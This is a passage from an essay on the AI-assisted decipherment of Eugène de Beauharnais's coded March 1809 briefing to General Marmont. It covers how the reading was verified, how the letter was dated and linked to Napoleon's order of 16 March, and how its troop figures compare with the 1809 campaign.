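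A shortage of labour is only part of the explanation. The plate was on Persée, its first line was on Cryptiana, and the partial key was on ARCSI's site under another general's name. Nobody brought the three together until September 2026. Bourdeau was getting through several ciphers a week, and he stopped because he could not find the plate, not because he lacked labour.

### Could a wrong key give readable French?

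A language model can write fluent French about Napoleon's armies, so fluent text does not by itself prove that anyone has broken a cipher. According to Cryptiana, Jim Sanborn, who made the Kryptos sculpture at CIA headquarters, received tens of thousands of meaningless "solutions" to its notoriously difficult coded passage from AI users and began charging $50 to look at one.

Church told Live Science that he did not believe his own result at first. He came to believe it because he could test it mechanically and saw "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output".

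A rough calculation supports him on coherence. Tant's table leaves about 120 signs open. If each could be any of 25 letters, there are 25^120 possible keys, or about 10^168. But French is predictable, and most wrong keys soon produce impossible strings of letters. Suppose, cautiously, that each further letter of text eliminates three-quarters of the wrong keys that remain. The number of letters needed to eliminate practically all of them is then

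n = 120 × log 25 / log 4 ≈ 280.

If each sign could also be a null or one of 29 words, the figure rises to about 350. The letter has 865 units beyond those that Tant's table covers, so it is more than long enough. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the theory behind such estimates in the 1940s.

This rules out a completely different key that happens to give good French, but the key could still be wrong for a few rare signs. Tomokiyo made this kind of mistake with a Venetian letter of 1552. He first took one sign for "in", which fitted both "Domino" and "in Italiano", and had nearly finished before he found that it was "no", as in "Domi-no" and "Italia-no".

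Names are also harder to decipher than ordinary words, because the statistics of French help much less with them. A solver has to recognise names such as Klagenfurt or Villach from maps and other letters, which is easier here because the Austrian towns in the briefing are well known.

Anyone can run the released script to regenerate the reading from the published files and see that the French follows from the signs and their values, without a model inventing or improving any of it. Running the script does not establish which of two possible values is correct for a sign that occurs only once, or whether the model read the marks on the plate correctly. Checking the marks requires comparing the transcription with the image, where similar marks are easy to confuse at nineteen pixels each.

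The French is also occasionally awkward. The opening, as Linternaute quotes it, has "la position d'armées françaises et alliées" instead of the expected "des armées". This could be the clerk's slip or a small error in the reading, but a model inventing the text would probably have used the more natural "des armées".

A more serious objection is that the model might have found Marmont's phrases because it was searching for them. Рябинина (2026), in *ИИ расшифровал послание Наполеона от 1809 года*, a Russian report based on The Daily Telegraph, gives this impression by describing the system as trying out words and comparing them with Marmont's surviving texts. Marmont's memoirs even include letters that Eugène sent him in the same month, so the program had samples of the right correspondence to imitate.

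Church therefore repeated the search without Marmont's writings or any other texts of the Napoleonic period. Antipov reports that the program recovered the same reading, which is good evidence that the result did not depend on the choice of texts. The model had no doubt learned a good deal about the period in training, and no one can remove that knowledge, but it could not make a fixed table of signs produce sensible French over 24 rows.

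The reading can be checked separately against the historical record, mainly Napoleon's correspondence, which mentions the same armies in the same order. Michael Rowe, a historian at King's College London, had this check in mind when he compared the letter to the Rosetta Stone. In remarks that Linternaute takes from Live Science, he talks about testing AI on a letter whose contents are already known.

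### Tomokiyo's review and the five uncertain signs

Tomokiyo examined the solution, moved the letter to the solved part of his list and corrected its date from 1807 to 1809. La Presse de Tunisie's *1809, l'ordre de Napoléon ; 2026, la solution* (2026) reported his verdict on 1 October. He was well qualified to judge the solution because he had reconstructed many old keys himself, and he had no special faith in AI. In February he had set his readers a simple number puzzle and noted with interest that AI had failed to solve it.

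So far, his is the only published review by a cipher historian. On 24 October The News International still described the letter as solved, with the same five signs in doubt.

Those five are ambiguous because each occurs only once, so the model could not test a value against a second occurrence. Together they make up less than half a percent of the 1,300 units. Antipov says the alternatives could slightly alter individual words but not the general meaning.

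Some of the doubtful signs are in the passages read as "sa Majesté" ("His Majesty") and "canailles" ("rabble"). The doubt about "sa Majesté" makes little difference to the meaning, because the writer is passing on orders he was charged to give, and only the emperor could have charged a viceroy of Italy to give them. "Sa Majesté" is also on Tant's list of words with their own signs, which makes the reading more likely.

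The exact word matters more for "canailles" ("rabble"), because readers have looked to the briefing for a hint of a word missing from Napoleon's order of 16 March. In the printed text of that order, three dots replace the word after "une poignée de" ("a handful of"). In the briefing, the writer tells Marmont not to let himself be intimidated by a few troops or a gathering of rabble, and a different insult would not change that advice. "Canailles" is one of the few words in the letter that cannot be determined from the cipher alone.

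## What the briefing says

The clerk switched from plain French to cipher in the middle of a sentence. The plain text lists the letters of the 8th, 14th and 20th, and the first enciphered words describe their contents. According to Linternaute, which draws on Church's transcription, the letters held "les ordres et instructions" that the emperor had told the writer to pass on. The writer then turns to the subject of the new letter, hastening ("je m'empresse") to tell Marmont where the French and allied armies are.

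Marmont's mail came by unreliable routes, so the list of dates was useful. If he had only two of the three letters, he would know that some of his orders were missing. The opening also separates those orders from the information that follows. On the 14th Eugène had promised that the armies would soon be facing each other at every point, and the briefing now gave Marmont the names, numbers and places involved.

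### The armies around Austria

The briefing lists six forces in Germany and Poland, nearly always with a commander, a strength and a location. Irina Sebeleva (2026) translates this list into Russian in *«Не бойтесь этого сброда»*, an article for the Russian magazine *Vokrug Sveta*. The briefing later mentions the Russians, the army of Friuli, Marmont's own corps and the reserves, in a passage that Ammon News reprints in English from Euronews.

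| Name in the briefing | Commander | Stated strength | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke of Danzig | Marshal François Joseph Lefebvre | 40,000 Bavarians | Munich and Passau |
| Prince Poniatowski | Józef Poniatowski | 30,000 Poles | on the Vistula, threatening Cracow |
| Prince of Ponte-Corvo | Marshal Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte | the Saxon army, no figure | before Dresden |
| Duke of Auerstädt | Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout | 80,000 French | Bayreuth |
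| Duke of Rivoli | Marshal André Masséna | 60,000 | Ulm and Donauwörth |
| General Oudinot | Nicolas Charles Oudinot | an elite corps of 40,000 | Augsburg, by other accounts of the campaign |
| The Russians | none named | no figure | marching against Austria |
| Army of Friuli | Eugène de Beauharnais | 80,000 | Friuli, in north-eastern Italy |
| Dalmatian corps | Auguste de Marmont | no figure | Dalmatia |
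| Reserves | none named | no figure | "everywhere in the rear" |

Four of the marshals appear only under titles that Napoleon had given them since 1806. Three of these commemorate victories. Lefebvre took the Baltic port of Danzig (now Gdańsk) in 1807, Davout beat the main Prussian army at Auerstedt in Thuringia in 1806, and Masséna had a large share in Bonaparte's victory at Rivoli, near Verona, in 1797. Bernadotte's title comes from Pontecorvo, a small town between Rome and Naples that had belonged to the pope. Poniatowski was a prince by birth, a nephew of the last king of Poland. Oudinot was not yet a marshal or a duke, so he is "General Oudinot". Marmont is also "General Marmont" in the first line, although he had been duke of Ragusa for a year.

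These titles did not disguise anyone, since any Austrian staff officer knew who the Duke of Rivoli was. They also made more work for the clerk, but headquarters evidently preferred correct form to a shorter message. "Maréchal" is on Tant's list of words with their own sign, so "maréchal Davout" would have taken about seven signs, while "Duc d'Auerstaedt", spelled out in full, takes fourteen.

The list isn't in geographical order, and Marmont would have needed a map to see the pattern. Anticlockwise from the north-east, the first army was the Polish one, on the Vistula in the Duchy of Warsaw, a state Napoleon had created in 1807. Cracow, further up the river, had been Austrian since the last partition of Poland in 1795, so the Poles were threatening Austrian territory. The Saxons stood in front of their capital, Dresden, about 40 kilometres from the border of Austrian Bohemia. Their king was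 also Duke of Warsaw and therefore sovereign of both armies, though each served under a commander loyal to Napoleon.

Davout's 80,000 men at Bayreuth, in what is now northern Bavaria, were roughly 50 kilometres from Bohemia's western edge. South of them, the Danube runs east towards Vienna. Masséna was on its upper course, at Ulm and Donauwörth, about 70 kilometres apart. Oudinot's men were gathering at Augsburg, between Masséna and Munich. Of these southern forces, Lefebvre's Bavarians were the furthest forward, with troops at Passau, on the Austrian border where the Inn joins the Danube. Ulm is some 250 kilometres west of Passau, so Masséna's troops there would have needed many days to march to its support.

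Eugène's army was south-west of Austria in Friuli, the plain between the Alps and the Adriatic. The Isonzo, at the plain's eastern edge, was the border between the Kingdom of Italy and Austria. Marmont was across the Adriatic, in the southernmost of the French and allied positions around Austria. The only long stretch of Austria's border without a French or allied army was in the south-east, along Ottoman territory.

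The six stated strengths add up to 330,000 men. Two-thirds of them, 220,000, were in southern Germany under Lefebvre, Davout, Masséna and Oudinot. Marmont could not help those four or expect direct help from them. The important figure for him was the 80,000 in Friuli, the army he was supposed to join.

The briefing's troop strengths are all in round tens of thousands. That could be enough for a commander who only needed to know roughly how many men were where, but it leaves unclear how closely the numbers matched the men actually present. The six strengths add up to slightly less than the 340,000 regulars Church gives Austria, so the writer's confidence had to come from the position of the armies around Austria and from the forces to which he gave no number.

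### Where the briefing places the Austrians

The writer also tells Marmont that the enemy is at Laybach, Klagenfurt, Villach and Salzburg, according to La Presse de Tunisie. All four were Austrian towns in 1809, and they form a rough line from south-east to north-west across the eastern Alps.

Laybach (Laibach in German) is Ljubljana, the capital of Slovenia. It stood on the main road from Vienna to the Adriatic, about 70 kilometres east of the Isonzo. Klagenfurt, now the capital of the Austrian province of Carinthia, is 65 kilometres to the north, across the Karawanken mountains. Villach is a little under 40 kilometres west of Klagenfurt. From there, one route crosses the pass at Tarvisio into Friuli and another follows the river Drava upstream towards the Tyrol. The Tyrol then belonged to Bavaria, which had received it from Austria after the war of 1805.

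Salzburg lies across the main Alpine chain from Villach, about 145 kilometres to the north-west. It had been Austrian for little more than three years and was close to the Bavarian border, about 115 kilometres from Munich. Troops there faced Lefebvre, while those in the other three towns faced Eugène.

Marmont already knew about the first three from Eugène's letter of 8 March. The inclusion of Salzburg, on the German front, showed him that the Austrians were not massing only against Eugène, even though the nearer towns might have given that impression.

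Laibach was the most awkward of these places for Marmont because it was on his land route to Eugène. It is about 220 kilometres north of Zara in a straight line, and much further by road. An Austrian army there could march west into Italy or turn against a French column coming up from Dalmatia. If it went west, Marmont would be behind it. Napoleon wanted to use him in that position, so Marmont needed to know about garrisons in the Alps even though he was on the Adriatic.

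None of the four towns is near the river Zermagna, where Marmont would have to cross into Austrian Croatia. He could reasonably conclude that the main Austrian forces were busy elsewhere and that he faced mostly local troops. This makes the advice at the end of the letter easier to understand.

### Adding up the sides

The writer then uses this survey to argue that Austria faces an attack from every side. He says that the Russians are marching against Austria ("les Russes marchent contre l'Autriche") and that the army of Friuli now has 80,000 men. He asks Marmont to add the Dalmatian corps to these forces, leaving aside the reserves.

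The briefing is vaguest about the Russians. It gives the direction of their march but not their commander, strength or location. Eugène had already called Russia a firm ally on 14 March, and the briefing goes further by reporting that Russian soldiers are on the move. In the letter, they complete the encirclement of Austria from the east. The briefing predates the campaign, so it cannot show how far the tsar's troops actually acted against Austria.

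Marmont's corps has a similar function. His 13,000 to 17,000 men would have added only 4 or 5 percent to the 330,000, but they formed a whole side of the encirclement. The sentence may also have pleased Marmont, who had complained that his post was obscure, because it presented his corps as one of the forces that completed the plan.

In the English text that Ammon News carries, Austria "will be attacked at once on every side", where "at once" could mean immediately or at the same time. Lrytas' *217 m. neįminta Napoleono paslaptis įveikta per 6 val* (2026), a Lithuanian report prepared from Euronews, has "vienu metu", meaning "at the same time". This version comes from the English, so it isn't independent evidence for the French, but its reading is the natural one because the whole passage is about the number of directions rather than the number of days.

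Рябинина also describes a simultaneous attack but puts it in the present tense, as if it had already begun. In that case, Marmont should already have been moving. The future tense in the English fits the rest of the letter and Napoleon's intention to let Austria attack first. Marmont could read it as a forecast of what Austria would face if it started a war.

The briefing concludes that Austria "court à sa perte", literally "runs to its loss". French speakers say this of someone who brings disaster on himself, so the phrase blames Vienna as well as predicting its defeat. The English version in Ammon News, "hastening toward her ruin", keeps both ideas. The Russian and Lithuanian translators use words closer to "doom" or "destruction" (*гибель* and *pražūtis*), which go further than the French and make the sentence sound more like a threat to wipe Austria out.

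In English the sentence also contains the word "consequently", which is very probably the CONSEQUENT that the clerk left in ordinary letters in row 14. If so, anyone who captured the sheet could see that the writer was drawing a conclusion there, but not what it was. It would also mean that the survey of armies and its final sum took up more than half of the 24 rows.

### "A few troops or a gathering of rabble"

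After informing his colleague with the usual courtesies, the writer ends the letter with advice. When Marmont receives the order to march, he must not ("Vous ne devez") let himself be overawed by "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles", which Ammon News translates as "a few troops or a gathering of rabble".

Two of the French expressions lose something in translation. The first is "vous en laisser imposer", usually translated as "intimidated". That is correct, but *en imposer* can also mean to impress someone with a false show, so the writer was warning Marmont against being bluffed as well as frightened. The warning was sensible because Marmont was about to enter hostile country with little cavalry, and he would often have to judge from a distance whether the men on the next ridge were a battalion or villagers with muskets.

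The second is "canailles", one of the few doubtful words in the reading. The singular, *la canaille*, means the rabble as a mass, but the plural usually means individual scoundrels, so "a gathering of scoundrels" would be a little closer than "a gathering of rabble". Both are insults. Lrytas has only "susirinkusi minia", a crowd that has gathered, so a Lithuanian reader would not guess that the viceroy's headquarters was insulting anyone. The headline of Sebeleva's article keeps the insult but leaves out the troops, turning the advice into "Don't be afraid of this rabble".

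The writer mentions two kinds of opponent. "Quelques troupes" are soldiers, presumably the Croatian units along the border, while the "rassemblement" sounds more like armed civilians or a hastily raised militia. Marmont could plausibly have met either on his road, and the writer makes light of both.

Marmont had reason to think that "a few troops" understated the enemy. In a letter of 8 March, Eugène had assigned him to hold down an Austrian force a third larger than his own. The letter's estimate and the briefing's description can't both have been meant as sober intelligence about the same enemy. The briefing's last sentence described the enemy this way to influence Marmont's conduct.

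### What the letter asked of Marmont

Linternaute takes the closing advice as an attempt to reassure an isolated commander, which is certainly part of its purpose. Cut off in Dalmatia, Marmont could easily have thought himself surrounded, since Austria lay between Zara and his friends. The survey gave him the view from Vienna, which had enemies on all sides, his corps among them.

The reassurance also put pressure on Marmont. Napoleon had given him permission to fall back on Zara if things went badly, and a cautious general could rely heavily on that. The briefing took away two reasons for staying there. Marmont could no longer say he did not know what the other armies were doing, and the briefing warned him that a small enemy force on the road would not excuse him.

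In the briefing, Marmont's order to march is still to come. The French reads "alors que vous recevrez ordre de marcher" ("when you receive the order to march"), with the verb in the future tense and *alors que* in its older sense of "when". The English and Lithuanian versions agree. Until that order came, the instructions in the three earlier letters and the standing ones from January remained in force.

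Marmont could use the briefing to decide how boldly to act once he was moving, and to judge which Austrian troops were likely to be in his way. He still depended on another courier, or on news that the army in Friuli had won, to know when to leave. Some accounts overstate the letter's role. Sebeleva, for example, writes that Marmont, having received this information, joined Napoleon's main forces, distinguished himself at Wagram and won his marshal's baton. The events did happen in that order, but the briefing contributed less to them than this wording suggests.

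## How the letter was dated and tied to Napoleon's order

The only readable line of the letter mentions the 8th, 14th and 20th but gives no month or year. The writer put "courant" ("of the current month"), which was enough for Marmont but did not tell later readers which month was meant. The 1807 date printed with the 1969 photograph therefore stood until Church published his reading.

The line is consistent with 1807, when Marmont was a general and spent the whole year in Dalmatia. Its form of address, plain "Général Marmont", is a poor guide to the date. It could suggest that the letter was written before Napoleon made him duke of Ragusa in 1808, and whoever chose 1807 may have reasoned this way or simply guessed. By October 1808 the war minister was opening letters to him with "Monsieur le duc", but Eugène was slow to use the new title. In the letters that Marmont printed in his memoirs,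 Eugène still writes "monsieur le général Marmont" on 14 March and 18 April 1809, adds the dukedom in May and drops it again in June.

### What rules out 1807

The deciphered text rules out the old date. The writer counts the Russians among the forces marching against Austria, but Russia was at war with France for the first half of 1807. Marmont himself had attacked a force near Castelnovo, at the mouth of the gulf of Cattaro, in the autumn of 1806 that he estimated included 7,000 Russians. The Russians did not hand over Cattaro until after the peace of Tilsit in July 1807.

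The ducal titles rule out the rest of that year. Napoleon created them at different times, so each gives an earliest possible date for the letter. The generals' ranks and the state of the war give latest possible dates.

| Clue | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Bernadotte is Prince of Ponte-Corvo | June 1806 or later |
| Lefebvre is Duke of Danzig | 1807 or later |
| Russia is an ally | July 1807 or later |
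| Masséna is Duke of Rivoli, Davout Duke of Auerstädt | 1808 or later |
| Davout and Masséna are dukes, not yet princes | before the autumn of 1809 |
| Marmont and Oudinot are generals, not marshals | before mid-July 1809 |
| War with Austria has not begun | before 10 April 1809 |

Masséna's and Davout's titles, together with the approaching war, narrow the date most, leaving only 1808 and the first months of 1809. Bernadotte's and Lefebvre's titles fit 1809 but also 1807. Marmont's rank rules out any date after the summer of 1809. It is the only one of these clues that anyone could have used before the letter was deciphered, because "Général" appears in the first line, which is not in cipher.

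The troop positions favour 1809 over 1808. Napoleon had little reason to line up Bavarians, Saxons and Poles along Austria's borders before the winter of 1808–09, and as late as January he found it hard to believe that the Austrians would attack. The Austrian positions also match what Eugène was hearing in March. The briefing lists Laybach, Klagenfurt and Villach in the same order as Eugène's letter of 8 March, and his letter of 20 March mentions the first two again. The match is good, but it would not establish the year on its own, because all three towns stood on important roads and the Austrians could have had troops there in other years.

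Tant's table on ARCSI's site was already headed 1809, which supports this but does not prove it, because two correspondents could keep using the same key for several years.

### Three letters from Milan

The best evidence for the exact month comes from the third volume of Marmont's memoirs and does not depend on the decipherment. The volume contains three letters that Eugène wrote to Marmont from Milan, dated 8, 14 and 20 March 1809. Marmont printed no others from that month.

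Such a match is unlikely to be accidental. Three days can be chosen from a 31-day month in 4,495 ways, and Marmont had been in Dalmatia for about 34 months when he marched out in May 1809. If Eugène had written to him on three random days in every one of those months, the chance of at least one accidental match would be below 1 percent. The true chance is somewhat higher because the three letters are exactly six days apart, which may mean that a courier left Milan on a regular schedule. But March 1809 also falls within the short period that fits the titles and the approaching war, and a coincidence on both counts is hard to believe.

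The contents also match. The briefing describes the earlier letters as orders the emperor had charged the writer to give, and Eugène used nearly this wording on 8 March ("Sa Majesté me charge expressément") and again on the 14th, when he passed on Napoleon's order to choose and mark out an entrenched camp on the Croatian frontier. The letter of the 20th fits less exactly, because Eugène repeats the instruction about the frontier without mentioning the emperor and gives more space to reports of Austrian movements.

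These letters also confirm that the briefing went out in Eugène's name, whichever of his officers drafted and enciphered it. "Mes lettres" ("my letters") in the clear line can only be his.

La Presse de Tunisie reports that the corrected date came from comparing the deciphered text with Napoleon's correspondence. The memoirs had been in print for more than a century before the photograph, so anyone who compared the two after 1969 could have corrected the date and identified the sender without deciphering any of the letter.

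The word "courant" shows that the writer was still in March. He would hardly have told Marmont that he "must have received" a letter sent the same day, so he wrote between 21 and 31 March. Church places the letter in the two weeks before Austria invaded Bavaria on 10 April. That is right if Eugène's staff wrote it on or after 27 March, but they could equally have written it up to six days earlier.

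### The order of 16 March

Napoleon's order is in the eighteenth volume of *Correspondance de Napoléon 1er* (Paris, 1865), which covers October 1808 to May 1809. On 16 March he told Eugène to let Marmont know where all the French and allied armies stood. Church quotes his instruction to send the information "dans une lettre chiffrée et par un officier intelligent" ("in a letter in cipher and by an intelligent officer").

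The timing of the order fits the briefing well. Eugène's letters of 14 and 20 March contain no survey of the French armies. If the order took about five days to travel from Paris to Milan, it reached him just after he sent the letter of the 20th. He would then have had to write again within days, and the briefing gives the 20th as the date of the previous letter.

| Point | Order of 16 March | Briefing |
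|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | Eugène to Marmont | Eugène to Marmont |
| Subject | the positions of the French and allied armies | the same, with commanders and strengths |
| Form | a letter in cipher | one clear line, then 24 rows of cipher |
| Carrier | an intelligent officer | unknown |
| Sequence of armies | the same in both | the same in both |
| The enemy in Marmont's way | "une poignée de…" ("a handful of…") | "quelques troupes ou un rassemblement de canailles" |

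Most of these matches would be easy to explain without the order. Eugène was Marmont's usual channel to the emperor, and any letter about troop positions sent by that route had to be in cipher. Nothing in the text points to the carrier. He would have been one of the few officers to make the journey that month, because Napoleon had ordered Eugène to keep back everyone who was due to join the army in Dalmatia, including a general named Vignolle.

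The shared sequence is much harder to explain as coincidence, because it follows neither geography nor rank. Poniatowski comes before three marshals, and Davout before Masséna, who was senior to him. Six commanders can be listed in 720 different orders, so two writers working independently would be very unlikely to choose the same one unless both were following a third document.

The troop numbers also suggest a source in Paris. Davout, Masséna and Lefebvre did not report to Milan, so Eugène had no returns of his own giving their strengths. The round figures look more like an emperor's overview than a staff officer's count.

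The figure of 80,000 men for the army of Friuli is more revealing, because Eugène commanded that army and knew where its divisions were. On 18 April he told Marmont that when the war began the army had been on both banks of the Adige, well to the west, with little strength in Friuli. In the coded letter he may have been repeating a figure and a place that Napoleon had given him, or he may have overstated the army's strength in Friuli himself to encourage Marmont.

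### The sentence that breaks off

In the printed order, Napoleon's remark about the opposition Marmont would meet stops at "par une poignée de…" ("by a handful of…"). The 1865 editors were working under orders from Napoleon III, Napoleon's nephew. They may have removed a coarse word to protect his uncle's dignity, or their copy may have had a gap.

At the corresponding place, the briefing has "un rassemblement de canailles" ("a gathering of rabble"). Both phrases consist of a noun for a group, then "de", then the people in it, so "canailles" is in the same position as the missing word. French shortens "de" to "d'" before a vowel. If the editors printed the "de" as they found it, the missing word began with a consonant, which rules out "Autrichiens" ("Austrians") and "insurgés" ("insurgents") but allows "canailles", "Croates" ("Croats"), "paysans" ("peasants"), "brigands" and "coquins" ("rascals").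 The editors would have had no reason to suppress "Croates" or "paysans", so if they cut the word on purpose, an insult is the best guess.

La Presse de Tunisie rightly calls the briefing's wording a paraphrase and not proof of the word Napoleon used. Eugène replaced the "handful" with "a few troops" and "a gathering", and he may have taken both from his own news. On 20 March he had told Marmont that the Croatian troops were on the move and that there was talk of a "rassemblement" (gathering) at Bihatsch and Novi (now Bihać and Novi Grad), on the Bosnian side of the Croatian border. Six words of the briefing's phrase could therefore come from that letter, at least in substance, which leaves only "canailles" as possibly Napoleon's. Eugène could have supplied that too, perhaps as a milder substitute for something Napoleon had dictated. "Canailles" is also one of the passages with a doubtful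 cipher sign. The briefing still makes it likely that Napoleon wrote something contemptuous about irregular fighters.

The letter Napoleon signed could restore it. Some of his letters to Eugène from these weeks are in private hands. RR Auction sold 29 of them, dated from 3 March to 23 June 1809. The order of 16 March falls within that period and may have been in the lot.

### Is this the letter Napoleon ordered?

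Live Science put "ordered by Napoleon" in its headline as fact. Church is more careful and calls the briefing "that letter, or one written to exactly that order". Napoleon wrote to Eugène often, with the auctioned letters alone averaging about one every four days, so he could easily have repeated or updated the instruction later in March. The briefing might have been written in response to that later instruction rather than the order in the printed volume.

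Eugène's office also sent some letters more than once. Marmont printed Eugène's instructions of 27 January with the note "Par duplicata" ("in duplicate") at the foot. A survey of all the armies was an obvious letter to send twice, since war was close and the sea route uncertain. The sheet in the photograph could be such a copy, and its clerk may have chosen different signs for the same French.

A third possibility, that Eugène drew up the survey without any instruction, is much less likely. He would have needed to get the German figures from somewhere and to have followed Napoleon's sequence by chance. The opening gives this possibility some support, because Eugène writes that he himself hastens to tell Marmont the news, and he credits the emperor only with the orders in the earlier letters. The briefing very probably carries out the order of 16 March, but it is a little less certain that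 this sheet is the one the intelligent officer carried.

A plaintext copy would help to decide this, but Marmont's memoirs do not include one. After the letter of 20 March, the next he printed from Eugène is dated 18 April, from Treviso. The gap doesn't show that the briefing failed to arrive, because Marmont also left out Eugène's letter of 10 April announcing the outbreak of hostilities, which the letter of 18 April mentions. He was publishing a selection, and a survey of armies that had since moved would have added little to the story of his own campaign.

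Eugène's side of the correspondence is more promising, because his staff must have had the French text in front of them when they enciphered it. Albert Du Casse edited the *Mémoires et correspondance politique et militaire du Prince Eugène* in ten volumes between 1858 and 1860, and the fourth reaches the spring of 1809. Nobody has reported a draft of the briefing from that edition or from Eugène's surviving papers. A dated draft would narrow the eleven-day range to a single day and show whether the clerk wrote "canailles".

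## How the briefing compares with the war that followed

The war that Eugène's headquarters was expecting, now called the War of the Fifth Coalition, began on 10 April 1809, ten to twenty days after Eugène's clerk enciphered the briefing. Archduke Charles led the main Austrian army across the river Inn into Bavaria, and his brother John invaded Italy at the same time. Their cousin Ferdinand invaded the Duchy of Warsaw a few days later. By the end of the month Austrian troops had also entered Dalmatia.

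In the briefing, as Ammon News translates it, Eugène told Marmont that Austria "will be attacked at once on every side". Instead, Austria attacked on four sides in April. This alone did not upset Napoleon's plans, because he had always meant to let the Austrians strike first. But the armies on Eugène's list had to defend themselves with far fewer men than he had told Marmont they had.

### The stated strengths and the real ones

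The actual strengths in this table are rounded. Historians' counts for each corps differ by several thousand, mainly because only some include attached cavalry, garrisons or the sick.

| Force | In the briefing | When the war began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davout | 80,000 at Bayreuth | about 60,000, moving to Regensburg | a third too high |
| Masséna | 60,000 at Ulm and Donauwörth | under 40,000 | more than half too high |
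| Oudinot | 40,000 | about 25,000 | more than half too high |
| Lefebvre | 40,000 at Munich and Passau | under 30,000 | about two-fifths too high |
| Eugène | 80,000 in Friuli | about 70,000 in the whole of northern Italy | total slightly high, place wrong |
| Poniatowski | 30,000, threatening Cracow | about 15,000, around Warsaw | double, and no threat to Cracow |
| Bernadotte | Saxon army at Dresden, no figure | under 20,000 at Dresden | place right |
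| Russians | marching against Austria | not yet across the border | wrong |

The briefing gives strengths for six forces that add up to 330,000 men, but those forces had roughly 235,000. Antipov writes that the numbers for some of the allied armies look inflated. That is true of the Bavarians and the Poles, but the briefing overstated the French corps under Masséna and Oudinot by a larger proportion than it did the Bavarians.

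Most of the exaggeration probably came from Napoleon. DeepTech's Chinese report *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) says the briefing's troop numbers match those in the order of 16 March almost item by item. Linternaute more cautiously calls them similar.

Napoleon may have been counting soldiers who had not arrived. According to Thiers, Napoleon was adding fourth and fifth battalions to every regiment that spring and calling up the conscripts of 1810 a year early. Many of these men were still in depots or on the road in March. The Polish figure has a similar explanation. The Duchy of Warsaw did have about 30,000 soldiers, but Napoleon had sent several of its regiments to Spain and put others into fortresses in Prussia and at Danzig, so Poniatowski could use only about half of them.

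He also exaggerated on principle. In October 1809 he wrote to Clarke, his war minister, that great captains had always made their own troops seem very numerous to the enemy, and the enemy seem very weak to their own troops. Eugène's letter closely fits the second half of that advice when it describes the troops on Marmont's road as "rabble". The large French numbers fit the first half less well, because the cipher was supposed to keep them from the Austrians. They were meant only for a French general, who would have planned better with the true numbers.

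Eugène's figure for his own army was the least exaggerated of the six, but his mistake about its position mattered much more than the exaggeration.

### Bavaria

The survey was most reliable for southern Germany. All four commanders were where Eugène said they were or within a few days' march, and they went on to fight the opening campaign there. But the positions were out of date within three weeks. By mid-April Davout had moved about 110 kilometres south-east from Bayreuth to Regensburg (Ratisbon to the French), and Masséna was at Augsburg with Oudinot.

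These corps were dangerously far apart, although Eugène's list made them look like parts of a ring closing on Austria. Regensburg is about 115 kilometres from Augsburg, and only the Bavarians and a smaller force from Württemberg stood between them. Thiers says Charles planned to exploit this gap by surprising the French before they could concentrate and crushing Davout at Regensburg. Napoleon, still in Paris, had sent Marshal Berthier ahead with provisional instructions. Berthier was an excellent chief of staff but no field commander, and he left Davout where he was.

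The Bavarians were the furthest forward and had to retreat at once. They left Munich, and an Austrian division entered it on 16 April. Only a garrison in the fortress at Passau held out. Lefebvre could not have stopped Charles on the Inn even with the 40,000 men mentioned in the briefing, because Charles had more than 120,000 there.

Napoleon reached the Danube on 17 April and ordered Davout and Masséna to march towards each other. Davout had to move along the river past most of the Austrian army, and fought his way through at Tengen on the 19th. The next day Napoleon took half of Davout's corps, together with the Bavarians and Württembergers, and broke the Austrian line at Abensberg. On the 21st he captured Landshut, which cut off Archduke Charles's left wing. He then learned that Davout was facing Charles again, turned north, and reached Eckmühl at midday on the 22nd in time to win the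 battle there. Charles retreated into Bohemia, and the French took Regensburg on the 23rd. The Austrians had lost at least 30,000 men in five days.

The French won, as Eugène was confident they would, but not for the reasons he gave. These four corps had about 70,000 fewer men than the briefing claims, and Napoleon won by moving his troops faster than Charles did.

Eugène was more accurate about the enemy. Antipov notes that the Austrian positions in the letter fit the directions of the April offensive well. John's army assembled around Villach, Klagenfurt and Laibach before it crossed the mountains into Friuli, and the division that took Munich had marched from Salzburg. But the four towns leave out the largest Austrian force, the main army that Charles had gathered in Bohemia. In the second half of March he was moving most of it south to the Inn. Two corps, about 50,000 men, stayed behind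 and attacked from Bohemia in April. Marmont could have used Eugène's list to work out which forces faced Italy, but it would have given him a poor idea of where Austria meant to strike hardest.

### Italy

The briefing was most misleading about the army of Friuli, the force that mattered most to Marmont. Eugène had about 70,000 men in northern Italy, including garrisons and divisions still arriving from the south and west, but he later admitted to Marmont that most were around the Adige, not in Friuli. The Adige at Verona is about 130 kilometres west of Sacile, where Eugène would fight the Austrians, and the border was even further east.

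John crossed it on 10 April. Eugène fell back while he collected his divisions, lost most of a rearguard at Pordenone on the 15th, and on the 16th attacked John near Sacile without waiting for the rest of his army. It was his first battle as a commander. He had between 35,000 and 37,000 men, slightly fewer than John and less than half the number he had quoted to Marmont. The French and Italians lost about 6,500 men, more than half of them prisoners, and the Austrians lost nearly 4,000. Eugène then retreated to the Adige, which left all of Friuli under Austrian control.

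Eugène might have won with 80,000 men on the spot, or Archduke John might not have attacked at all. When Eugène gave that figure, he may have meant the army he expected to have in Friuli by the time Marmont received an order to march. If so, his letter was wrong to give it as the size of his army "today".

Eckmühl changed the position in Italy. John could not stay on the Adige while Napoleon marched on Vienna behind him, and in early May he turned back. Eugène followed and beat him on the river Piave on 8 May. Eugène's troops then pushed through the Alps via Villach and Klagenfurt, while General Macdonald led the army's right wing through Trieste to Laibach, where several thousand Austrians surrendered on 22 May. On 14 June Eugène beat John again at Raab (now Győr) in Hungary. The army of Friuli eventually fulfilled the promise in the briefing, but only after a defeat and about a month later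 than Marmont would have needed.

### Poland and Russia

Eugène correctly placed Poniatowski on the Vistula but wrongly had him threatening Cracow. Cracow is about 250 kilometres from Warsaw, and Poniatowski had too few men even to defend Warsaw. Ferdinand crossed the border on 15 April with about 30,000 Austrians. On the 19th Poniatowski met them at Raszyn, just outside Warsaw, with some 12,000 to 14,000 men, including a small Saxon contingent. He held his ground until night and lost about 1,400 men. Two days later he agreed to give up Warsaw without a siege, and the Austrians entered on the 23rd.

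*1809 Campagne de Pologne* (Fedorowicz, 1911) prints French documents that readers can use to test the figure of 30,000 more closely. They cover this part of the war from its beginning to the occupation of Warsaw.

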